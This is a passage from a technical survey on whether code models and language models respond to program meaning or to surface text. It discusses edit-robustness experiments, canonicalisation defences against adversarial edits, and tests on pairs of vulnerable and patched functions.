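*Soft-Labeled Contrastive Pre-training for Function-level Code Representation* (2022) objects that automatically edited programs tend to keep the structure of the original, so a model might match them by learning the editing tool's patterns instead of what the code means. ContraCode's data make this plausible. Equivalent versions differed in 65% of their tokens on average, and unrelated programs in 86%, so token overlap alone would often identify the equivalent version.

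One response is to make the non-equivalent programs in contrastive training harder to distinguish from the original. *Towards Learning (Dis)-Similarity of Source Code from Program Contrasts* (2021) adds a copy of each program with a bug inserted, and trains the model to represent that copy differently from the original. Word overlap doesn't help the model much here, because the buggy copy may resemble the original more closely than the equivalent copy does. However, *A Systematic Literature Review on Detecting Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that contrastively trained detectors often fail to separate vulnerable code from safe code.

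### Training on one edit and testing on another

Risse and Böhme (2023), in *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection*, ran the missing test. They fine-tuned six pretrained transformers, including CodeBERT, VulBERTa and PLBART, to detect security vulnerabilities in C and C++ code. Their ten basic edits were:

- renaming the function, or renaming or reordering its parameters;
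- inserting code that never runs, a comment, or whitespace;
- removing all comments, or pasting in code from the training set as a comment;
- moving the function's body into a separate function, or adding an extra function and calling it.

An eleventh option applied one of these ten at random to each function. Risse and Böhme required only that an edit leave the correct label unchanged, which is a weaker condition than preserving behaviour. Reordering a function's parameters, for example, can leave the label unchanged but breaks any program that still calls the function with the old order.

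They first edited only the test programs, then applied the same edit to both the training and test programs, and finally trained on one edit and tested on another. The table gives the average change, in percentage points, compared with a normally trained model tested on unedited programs. Devign is the collection of C functions that Hort and colleagues also used, and VulDeePecker is a second collection.

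| Programs edited | Accuracy on Devign | F1 on VulDeePecker |
|---|---|---|
| Test programs only | −2.5 | −4.3 |
| Training and test programs, same edit | −0.7 | −0.8 |
| Training and test programs, different edits | −3.2 | −5.9 |

Training models on the same edit used to test them recovered most of the performance they had lost to it. Models trained on a different edit did slightly worse on the edited test programs, on average, than models that had never trained on edited code.

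Risse and Böhme report an additional loss of 30% on Devign and 78% on VulDeePecker, but these are percentages of small drops. On VulDeePecker, one model's loss more than tripled, but only from 0.6 to 2.0 points, and two of the six models did slightly better after training on a different edit.

Every training program contained the chosen edit, so a model trained only on functions with an inserted comment, for example, was tested on functions that lacked the comment and had a different edit. Either difference could have lowered its accuracy. A supplementary analysis largely separates the two effects by comparing each retrained model's accuracy on edited programs with its own accuracy on unedited ones. The losses in accuracy were very similar to those of normally trained models. Training on one edit therefore seems to have left the models about as sensitive to other edits as before, and the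 extra loss probably came from lower accuracy on unedited code.

Training on a mixture of edits worked better. When each training function received one of nine edits at random, the models recovered part of the accuracy they had lost on the tenth. But some of the ten edits are similar. Three involve comments, for example, so a model tested on one kind of comment edit had usually trained on another. The partial recovery may reflect transfer between similar edits rather than a general ability to ignore irrelevant text.

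Insertions and reorderings generally did more harm than other edits, but there is no separate figure for inserting code that never runs. Pasting training code into a comment turned between 2% and 12% of all predictions from right to wrong, depending on the model. Comments don't affect how a program runs, so the added text alone caused these errors.

Extra whitespace lowered accuracy by less than one point on average. The drop was also small for VulBERTa, although whitespace had appeared to reverse about half of its answers on the same data in the experiment by Hort and colleagues. This makes it more likely that their result came from matching edited programs with the wrong originals.

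### Vulnerable functions and their repaired versions

A model that ignores every small edit would look perfectly robust in these tests, but it would also ignore the small edit that fixes a vulnerability. Risse and Böhme therefore collected the repaired version of each vulnerable function in Devign, for a total of 26,200 functions, half vulnerable and half repaired.

| Trained on | Accuracy on standard Devign functions | Accuracy on vulnerable and repaired pairs |
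|---|---|---|
| Standard Devign functions | 65.7% | 43.4% |
| Vulnerable and repaired pairs | 55.9% | 59.8% |

After standard training, the six models scored between 29% and 53% on the pairs. A model that couldn't detect the repair would give both members of a pair the same answer and score 50%. CodeBERT, at 29%, labeled repaired functions vulnerable more often than unrepaired ones. Risse and Böhme do not explain this. One possible cause is that developers fixed some functions more than once, so the version after one fix appears in the training data as the vulnerable version before the next.

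Labelling errors also limit how well any model could do. When Risse and Böhme checked 100 of the supposedly vulnerable functions by hand, they confirmed a vulnerability in 68, found none in 23, and could not decide about the other nine. Still, mislabelled pairs can't explain why the same models did well above chance on standard functions and no better than chance on pairs. Standard training had mostly not taught them what distinguishes a flawed function from its repaired version.

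### Larger models in 2026

The six models in that study are small by current standards. In *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five language models from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They trained one version of each model to give only a verdict and another to explain its reasoning first. GPT-5.4 wrote the explanations used for training, with access to the correct label and the developer's description of the fix.

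After training on vulnerable functions and unrelated safe ones, the verdict-only models correctly classified 75% to 82% of new functions of the same sort. On pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions, they flagged 97% of the vulnerable functions as vulnerable, but also 94% to 95% of the repaired ones. Their accuracy on the pairs was about 58%, barely above the roughly 56% from always answering "vulnerable".

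Huang and colleagues also applied seven edits to the test programs, including inserting unreachable code. F1 fell by 4 to 7 points for the verdict-only models and usually by about 1 point or less for the models that reasoned first. On this measure, learning to reason made the models much more robust without any training on edited programs. But the reasoning models were right on only 52% to 55% of the pairs. Their scores were stable even though their answers depended little on whether a function contained the flaw.

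This uses newer models to repeat the test on repaired functions, but it does not repeat the test of whether training on one edit helps against another. The results also combine all seven edits, so the effect of dead code alone is unknown.

*ConceptCoder* (2026) used a harsher version of dead code. It inserted calls to library functions that had appeared in the training data only in programs with the opposite label, and renamed variables in the same way. Adding a stage of training on code concepts made all nine models more robust to these changes than ordinary fine-tuning did, though their scores remained low. This is limited evidence that robustness can come from something other than training on the edits themselves.

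It is also unclear what a model learns from training on edited programs. *SemRep* (2026), which trains a model explicitly on behaviour-preserving rewrites, says the model may either convert edited code into a standard form before working on it or get better at reasoning about equivalence. A conventional program can do the conversion instead of the model.

### Rewriting every program into one form

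Canonicalisation rewrites each program into a standard form before the model processes it, during both training and use. Two rules are enough for the `countEven` example. One deletes local variables that are never read and whose values are constants, and the other joins a declaration to the assignment that immediately follows it.

| Version of `countEven` | Delete unused variables | Join declarations |
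|---|---|---|
| Original | deletes `limit` | no change |
| With `label` added | deletes `limit` and `label` | no change |
| With `limit` removed | no change | no change |
| With `count` split | deletes `limit` | joins `int count;` and `count = 0;` |

All four end up identical to the version with `limit` removed.

The tool has to reapply its rules until the program stops changing, because one deletion can make another possible. In `int a = 5; int b = a;`, `a` becomes unused only after the tool deletes `b`.

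Let $N$ be the canonicaliser and $f$ a deterministic model. If a program $x$ and its edited version $x'$ satisfy $N(x) = N(x')$, then $f(N(x)) = f(N(x'))$. An attacker therefore cannot change the model's output using only edits that the canonicaliser's rules undo, however long the search. Adversarial training does not guarantee this, because it exposes the model only to the attacks run during training.

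Wang, Alhanahnah and colleagues (2020), in *Robust and Accurate Authorship Attribution via Program Normalization*, tested the idea on the contest programs and attribution systems of Quiring and colleagues. Their rules use the Clang compiler's tools to remove unused variables and functions, move declarations of loop variables into the loop statement, and standardise number types and input commands, among other things. Each rule lowers a count, such as the number of unused variables, so the process must eventually stop. By their count, the rules cover 35 of the 42 options in the original attack.

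| System | No attack | All 42 options | Only the 7 options not covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 90.4% | 0.8% | 10.2% |
| Random forest, canonicalised | 76.1% | 70.2% | 37.3% |
| Neural network | 88.4% | 0.9% | 21.1% |
| Neural network, adversarially trained | 76.7% | 25.1% | 26.2% |
| Neural network, canonicalised | 78.7% | 71.5% | 49.9% |

The last column is a better guide to safety than the middle one. The search in the middle column covered all 42 options without being limited to the seven that work, so much of it went on edits that the canonicaliser undid. An attacker who knows the rules could use only those seven, and against such an attacker the canonicalised systems identify the right author in 37% to 50% of cases.

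The comparison with adversarial training is somewhat unfair because Wang and colleagues used a weaker attack during training, as the full one would have taken too long. The network reached about 60% accuracy against the weaker attack but only 25% against the full one. Even with the weaker attack, adversarial training took more than 20 days, while canonicalising the whole collection took less than 12 hours.

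Canonicalisation lowered the two systems' accuracy on unattacked programs by 10 to 14 points, because coding style is evidence of authorship and the rules erase some of that style. It can also erase useful clues in other tasks, such as the unused `err` in the earlier `save` function or, if the rules also standardise names, the variable names that code2vec relied on. Wang and colleagues left names alone for this reason, and this is partly why their systems remained open to attack.

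### What a canonicaliser can miss

A perfect canonicaliser would give two programs the same form exactly when they behaved the same. It would therefore decide program equivalence, which no algorithm can do in general, so real canonicalisers handle a list of known edits. Suppose someone adds this line inside the loop of `countEven`:

```java
if (v % 2 == 2) count = 0;
```

A remainder after division by 2 is never 2, so the assignment never runs. A tool that checks only for unused variables would leave the line in the model's input. Language models can canonicalise code more flexibly. *Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models* (2025) found that they usually removed inserted dead code but were much less reliable at undoing equivalent rewrites.

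Rules can also fail on edits they are supposed to cover. Attacks using only the 35 options covered by Wang and colleagues' canonicaliser still lowered accuracy by 4 to 5 points, whereas a perfect canonicaliser would have reduced their effect to zero. A faulty rule does more harm in a canonicaliser than in a test, because it can give programs with different behaviour the same form, so the model cannot tell them apart. Wang and colleagues' rules include the unsafe replacement of `float` with `double` described earlier.

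Compiler tools also have trouble with incomplete code, because they generally need the definitions of the types and functions that a program refers to, and an isolated function may not include them. *Style, Not Self* (2026) describes a simpler canonicaliser that needs only a syntax tree. It removes comments and type annotations from Python programs and gives local variables standard names, but leaves the names that tests or other code depend on. Only four of 3,084 short programs failed to parse. But one early version missed some variable names and the next broke import statements inside functions, so the researchers had to repeat part of their experiment twice.

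Programs must also have the same form in training and in use. *Revisiting Pre-trained Language Models for Vulnerability Detection* (2025) reports that removing line breaks from test programs lowered the performance of one detector, PDBERT, by about 6.9%, because its training programs had kept them. *LLMxCPG* (2025) cuts a program down to the parts relevant to a possible vulnerability before passing them to a language model. This removes many irrelevant edits.

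When canonicalisation works, the compiler tool recognises and removes the unused variable before the model sees the code. Even a model that chose method names by counting semicolons would then give all four versions of `countEven` the same name, because it would receive the same code each time.

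## Whether models notice edits that do change behaviour

A model that gave every method the name `process` would pass every metamorphic test described so far. An unchanged answer is therefore evidence that a model follows a program's behaviour only if the model also changes its answer when the behaviour changes. To test this, an experimenter needs two edits for each program, one that leaves its behaviour alone and one that changes it:

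| | Answer stays the same | Answer changes |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour stays the same | Robust | Misled by irrelevant text |
| Behaviour changes | Misses the change | Sensitive |

The two rows combine into a single number:

$$P(\text{answer changes} \mid \text{behaviour changes}) - P(\text{answer changes} \mid \text{behaviour stays the same})$$

The `process` model scores $0 - 0 = 0$. A model that reacts to every edit scores $1 - 1 = 0$, and one that changes its answer at random after 40% of edits scores $0.4 - 0.4 = 0$. A positive score means that the model reacts more to behaviour-changing edits than to behaviour-preserving ones, but perhaps only because the behaviour-changing edits alter more text. The two kinds of edit should therefore look as similar as possible.

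### The same line, dead or live

An example from *Probing Model Signal-Awareness via Prediction-Preserving Input Minimization*, by Suneja, Zheng and colleagues (2020), can be turned into a closely matched pair. This C code has a bug, because it writes to position 93 of an array with only 55 elements:

```c
int a = 93;
char arr[55];
arr[a] = 'X';
return 0;
```

A graph network with an F1 score of 99 correctly labelled the code "buggy". The researchers then added `a = 43;` just before the return statement. Nothing reads `a` after that point, so the line is dead code and the bug remains, but the network now labelled the code "non-buggy".

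Moving the new line up by one place makes it live:

```c
int a = 93;
char arr[55];
a = 43;
arr[a] = 'X';
return 0;
```

The program now writes to position 43, which exists, so "non-buggy" is the correct label. Suneja and colleagues did not test this version. If the network had classified it as "non-buggy" too, an experimenter who ran only this test would have concluded that the network had detected the fix. The dead and live versions contain exactly the same lines, so neither length nor vocabulary could explain a difference in the network's output.

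### When an answer should change

A change in behaviour does not always change the right answer. Here are three such edits to `countEven`:

| Edit | Output for 2, 4, 5, 8 | Suitable name |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | `countEven` |
| Replace `v % 2 == 0` with `v % 2 != 0` | 1 | `countOdd` |
| Start `count` at 1 | 4 | `countEven` |
| Stop when `count` reaches 100 | 3 | `countEven` |

A method's name describes its purpose, so a programmer who started the count at 1 by mistake would still call the method `countEven`. A short summary, such as "counts the even numbers in a list", could also stay the same, though a detailed one should mention the starting value. A vulnerability detector's output should change only if the edit adds or removes a vulnerability, and there is little reason for an authorship model's output to change when behaviour does.

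Output prediction is the easiest case to check, because the experimenter can run the edited program and see whether the output for the chosen input changes. *Evaluating the Generalization Capabilities of Large Language Models on Code Reasoning* (2025) also counts how often a model "reverts", meaning it gives the original program's output for the edited program. A reversion suggests the model recalled or assumed the familiar version, while any other wrong answer looks more like a mistake in tracing the code.

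### Summaries, names and outputs

*An Empirical Study on Capability of Large Language Models in Understanding Code* (Nguyen, Vu and colleagues, 2024) measured the robustness and sensitivity of Code Llama, DeepSeek-Coder, MagicCoder and GPT-3.5. Each model wrote Java and Python solutions to 164 programming problems, then answered questions about its own code, so that its failures were less likely to come from unfamiliarity with the code.

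The researchers used four edits that preserved behaviour: converting between `for` and `while` loops, swapping the branches of an `if` statement, renaming variables and reordering parameters. Four other edits changed behaviour by negating a condition, removing a condition but keeping the code it controlled, replacing an arithmetic operator, or deleting a variable's definition. None of the eight edits inserts dead code.

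Robustness here is the average similarity between a model's answers before and after a harmless edit, and sensitivity is the average difference after an edit that changes behaviour. For summaries, the researchers converted each text into a vector that represents its meaning and compared the vectors. The table shows how much the answers changed after each kind of edit, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged over the four models and two languages.

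| Task | Harmless edits | Behaviour-changing edits | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, by meaning | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Method names, exact match | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.12 |
| Method names, word by word | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| Output prediction | 0.36 | 0.47 | 0.11 |

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the models were better at robustness than at sensitivity. In output prediction, the models kept 64% of their answers after harmless edits but changed only 47% after edits that altered behaviour. For exact method names, the two scores are almost equal, at 0.55 and 0.57. This comparison can mislead, because a model that changed its answer at random after 40% of edits would also score higher on robustness (0.6) than on sensitivity (0.4). The last column is more informative and less favourable to the models. Edits that altered behaviour changed names and outputs only slightly more often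 than harmless edits did, and changed summaries no more often.

Even a perfect model might not have scored 1 on sensitivity. Nguyen and colleagues do not report checking that each behaviour-changing edit altered the output for the inputs they used, so some of the unchanged predictions may have been correct. The measure for summaries may also be too coarse, since "checks whether a number is prime" and "checks whether a number is not prime" could have very similar vectors. Some failures were clear, though. For example, after the researchers negated two conditions in a prime-number test, the function returned false for every number from 2 upwards, yet Code Llama's summary hardly changed.

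The models in the study also had to list which statements in a program depend on which others. They found at most 5% of the links between a value and the later statements that use it, which are the links that reveal a dead assignment. They found 24% to 54% of the links between a condition and the code it controls. Listing every link in a program is harder than following the few that matter for one question, so the 5% probably understates what the models could do in practice.

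Newer models detect many more changes. In *Using Mutation-Analysis to Examine an LLM's Ability to Summarize Code*, Khatib, Vasilescu and colleagues (2026) made 150 behaviour-changing edits to 50 human-written Python programs. They read the summaries from before and after each edit, rather than comparing vectors, and checked whether they could identify the change. They identified 49.3% of the edits from GPT-4's summaries and 85.3% from GPT-5.2's. Random rewording could not raise a model's score, because the summaries had to reveal the particular change.

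In one of GPT-4's failures, an edit made a function return the last item of a heap instead of the first, which is the smallest. GPT-4 still wrote that the function returned the smallest item. But the researchers also counted a failure when the summaries of the original and edited code were both accurate and neither mentioned the detail that had changed. In one such case, a function stopped returning a value that the rest of the program needed, and neither summary mentioned that value. GPT-5.2's summaries were therefore wrong in at most 14.7% of cases, and probably fewer.

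GPT-4's score also depended heavily on the program's complexity. On a separate set of 12 programs written mostly by GPT-4, the score fell from 76.5% for single functions to 17.3% for multithreaded programs. The study used no harmless edits, so it covers only the second row of the two-by-two table.

Models can miss a change in a task when the function keeps its familiar name. *Small Edits, Big Consequences* (2025) edited the written instructions for programming tasks instead of the programs. When the instructions kept the function's original name, models passed 85% of the time after large deletions but adapted to only 54% of the small wording changes that altered the task. Replacing the name with a neutral word made them adapt more often.

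### Completing an edited program

In code completion, an edit that preserves a program's behaviour can still change the correct ending. For *Do Large Code Models Understand Programming Concepts?* (2024), Hooda, Christodorescu and colleagues edited complete Python solutions without changing what they do, confirmed this with tests, and then cut off the end of each program for a model to write. A model that supplied the original ending would often fail.

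One of their edits breaks the link between a variable's definition and its later uses. Suppose the original function replaces the list `values` with a shorter list of the same name and ends with `return len(values)`. The edit gives the shorter list a random name:

```python
def count_even(values):
    qxwvk = [v for v in values if v % 2 == 0]
    return len(
```

The right completion is now `qxwvk)`. The old ending, `values)`, would still run, but for the input 2, 4, 5, 8 it would return 4 instead of 3. To choose correctly, a model has to work out which variable holds the value the program needs, much as it would to recognise a dead assignment.

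Another edit swaps the branches of an `if` statement and negates the condition. The researchers cut the program just after the condition, so the model has to write the block that originally came second. But swapping two independent statements does not change the correct completion.

The table shows how often each edit turned a passing completion into a failing one or the reverse, among the problems the model solved in at least one version. The problems come from CodeContests, a collection of programming-contest tasks.

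| Model | Swap independent statements | Rename variables at random | Swap `if` branches | Break definition-use link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 5.1% | 11.3% | 14.9% | 21.6% |
| StarCoder | 6.4% | 16.9% | 30.9% | 22.9% |
| Code Llama 34B | 7.0% | 16.5% | 32.0% | 26.6% |
| Llama 2 7B | 13.2% | 29.1% | 29.7% | 34.1% |

The edits that changed which ending was correct had much more effect than the one that didn't. Strange names are unlikely to be the whole reason, because breaking a single link affected GPT-4 about twice as often as giving random names to variables throughout the program. But the columns cover different sets of programs, because only 277 were suitable for breaking a link, compared with 1,000 for each of the other edits.

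Unfamiliar code seems to explain part of the effect of swapping branches. In StarCoder's training data, `>` is 3.8 times as common as `<=`. Replacing `>` with `<=` lowered the share of correct completions by 17 percentage points, while the reverse replacement lowered it by only 1.5 points.

### Vulnerable functions and their patches

A security patch is a natural example of an edit that changes behaviour. The edit is often small, but it changes the correct answer. Risse and Böhme found that trained vulnerability detectors often miss the change. Huang and colleagues found the same and call this failure the "semantic trap". They also trained models on pairs of vulnerable and patched functions, both with and without explicit reasoning. The table gives the average for their five models on the paired test.

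| Safe functions in training | Answer format | Vulnerable functions flagged | Patched functions flagged | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated functions | Verdict only | 97.3% | 94.6% | 2.7 |
| Unrelated functions | Reasoning first | 60.4% | 55.8% | 4.5 |
| Patched versions | Verdict only | 70.5% | 61.0% | 9.5 |
| Patched versions | Reasoning first | 52.4% | 46.9% | 5.5 |

When models were trained on unrelated functions, teaching them to reason before answering cut the share of patched functions they flagged as vulnerable from 95% to 56%. The share of vulnerable functions they flagged fell almost as much, so the models mainly flagged fewer functions overall. Training on pairs of vulnerable and patched functions widened the gap between the two shares more, but even the best average gap was less than ten percentage points.

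Reasoning also lowered the models' scores on the easier test, which mixes vulnerable functions with unrelated safe ones. Their average F1 fell from 82 to 65, mostly because they missed more vulnerabilities. The same models were more stable under harmless edits, which hardly changed their F1. Some of that stability may have come from their low scores, since the score of a model already close to guessing has less room to fall.

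The 95% figure may exaggerate the problem. The verdict-only models trained on unrelated functions flagged 97% of the vulnerable functions in the paired test but only 83% in the easier one, although both collections draw on the same vulnerable functions. If the researchers split each collection into training and test sets separately, many vulnerable functions in the paired test would also have been in the training data. The models could then have recognised these functions and mistaken the nearly identical patched versions for them.

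Larger models without this fine-tuning have similar trouble. Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, tested seven models on 1,000 pairs, showing them one function at a time. These are the results for four of them:

| Model | Both right | Both flagged | Neither flagged | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 25.4% | 53.0% | 17.9% | 3.7% |
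| Qwen3 8B | 20.7% | 44.3% | 23.7% | 11.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 17.7% | 53.3% | 27.1% | 1.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.1% | 81.9% | 5.1% | 1.9% |

A model that flagged functions at random with probability $p$ would get both functions right in $p(1-p)$ of pairs and both wrong in the same share. For a coin toss, each share would be 25%. Grok 4.3 also got both right in about 25% of pairs, but it got both wrong in only 3.7%. Cichoń and Dmitruk subtract the both-wrong share from the both-right share, which gives 21.7 percentage points for Grok and 9.2 for GPT-5.2. This equals the share of vulnerable functions flagged minus the share of patched ones flagged, the same measure as in the "difference" column for the fine-tuned models. Of 68 models, most of them smaller open ones, 37 had a difference statistically indistinguishable from zero.

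The usual score, F1, does not show whether models notice edits that change behaviour. GPT-5.2 had the highest F1 of the seven models, at 0.67, but a model that flagged every function would get the same score.

Part of the difficulty lies in the test. Cichoń and Dmitruk cite evidence that many functions are vulnerable only because of how other code calls them, and the function's own code doesn't show this. Still, the models do pick up at least some information about the patch. For six small open models, the researchers trained a simple classifier on the model's internal values as it processed a function. The classifier ranked the vulnerable function above its patched version in 81% to 82% of pairs, while the models' own verdicts did so in 50% to 57%. Ranking two functions is easier than judging one, however. The classifier also responded partly to code that patches add, so it may have learned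 what a typical safety check looks like.

*TREAT* reports that GPT-4.1 judged both functions correctly in 90.8% of pairs from the PrimeVul collection, while the seven models that Cichoń and Dmitruk tested did so in only 7% to 18%. The gap more likely comes from how the researchers presented or scored the pairs than from GPT-4.1's ability. *Beyond True or False* (2026) found that 30% of correct verdicts relied on incorrect reasoning, and that fewer than 30% of responses reasoned correctly about both versions of a function.

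### Deleting code until the answer changes

A patch removes a bug by changing a few lines. Suneja and colleagues instead deleted as much of a program as they could without changing the model's answer, then checked whether the bug was still there. They call a model "signal-aware" if its answer depends on the bug itself. Their method has five steps:

1. Start with a vulnerable function that the model correctly flags.
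2. Delete part of it, trying large pieces first and smaller ones later.
3. Keep the deletion if the remaining code compiles, contains no new bug, and still gets flagged by the model.
4. Continue until no single token can go without breaking one of these conditions.
5. Check whether the original bug is still present, mainly with Infer, a tool that looks for bugs without running the program.

If the bug has gone and the model still answers "vulnerable", the model has missed a change that should have altered its answer. Ordinary recall is the share of vulnerable functions that a model flags. *Signal-aware recall* counts only those whose shortened version still contains the bug. The table gives the results for a graph network trained separately on three collections:

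| Collection | Recall | Signal-aware recall |
|---|---|---|
| s-bAbI, artificial programs with one type of bug | 99.7% | 62.7% |
| Juliet, artificial programs with many types of bug | 99.9% | 76.8% |
| Functions from five GitHub projects | 69.8% | 60.8% |

Two other networks, one that processes code as a sequence and one that processes it like an image, lost similar amounts. Despite their different designs, the three networks flagged mostly the same functions in the artificial collections, and the bug remained in mostly the same ones. Suneja and colleagues take this as a sign that all three had learned the same quirks of the data.

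The smaller loss on real code is not necessarily a good sign. The graph network was only 59% accurate on that code, and a bug can remain after the deletions even if the model did not base its answer on it.

The shortened programs can also be strange. In one, the deletions removed the line that wrote past the end of an array but also turned an ordinary loop into `for (;;)`, which never ends. The researchers counted the result as bug-free because the original error was gone, although an endless loop is itself a bug. A model trained only on complete functions might flag such a fragment just because it looks wrong. *Data-Driven AI Model Signal-Awareness Enhancement and Introspection* (2021) therefore adds shortened programs to the training data, which should make such fragments more familiar.
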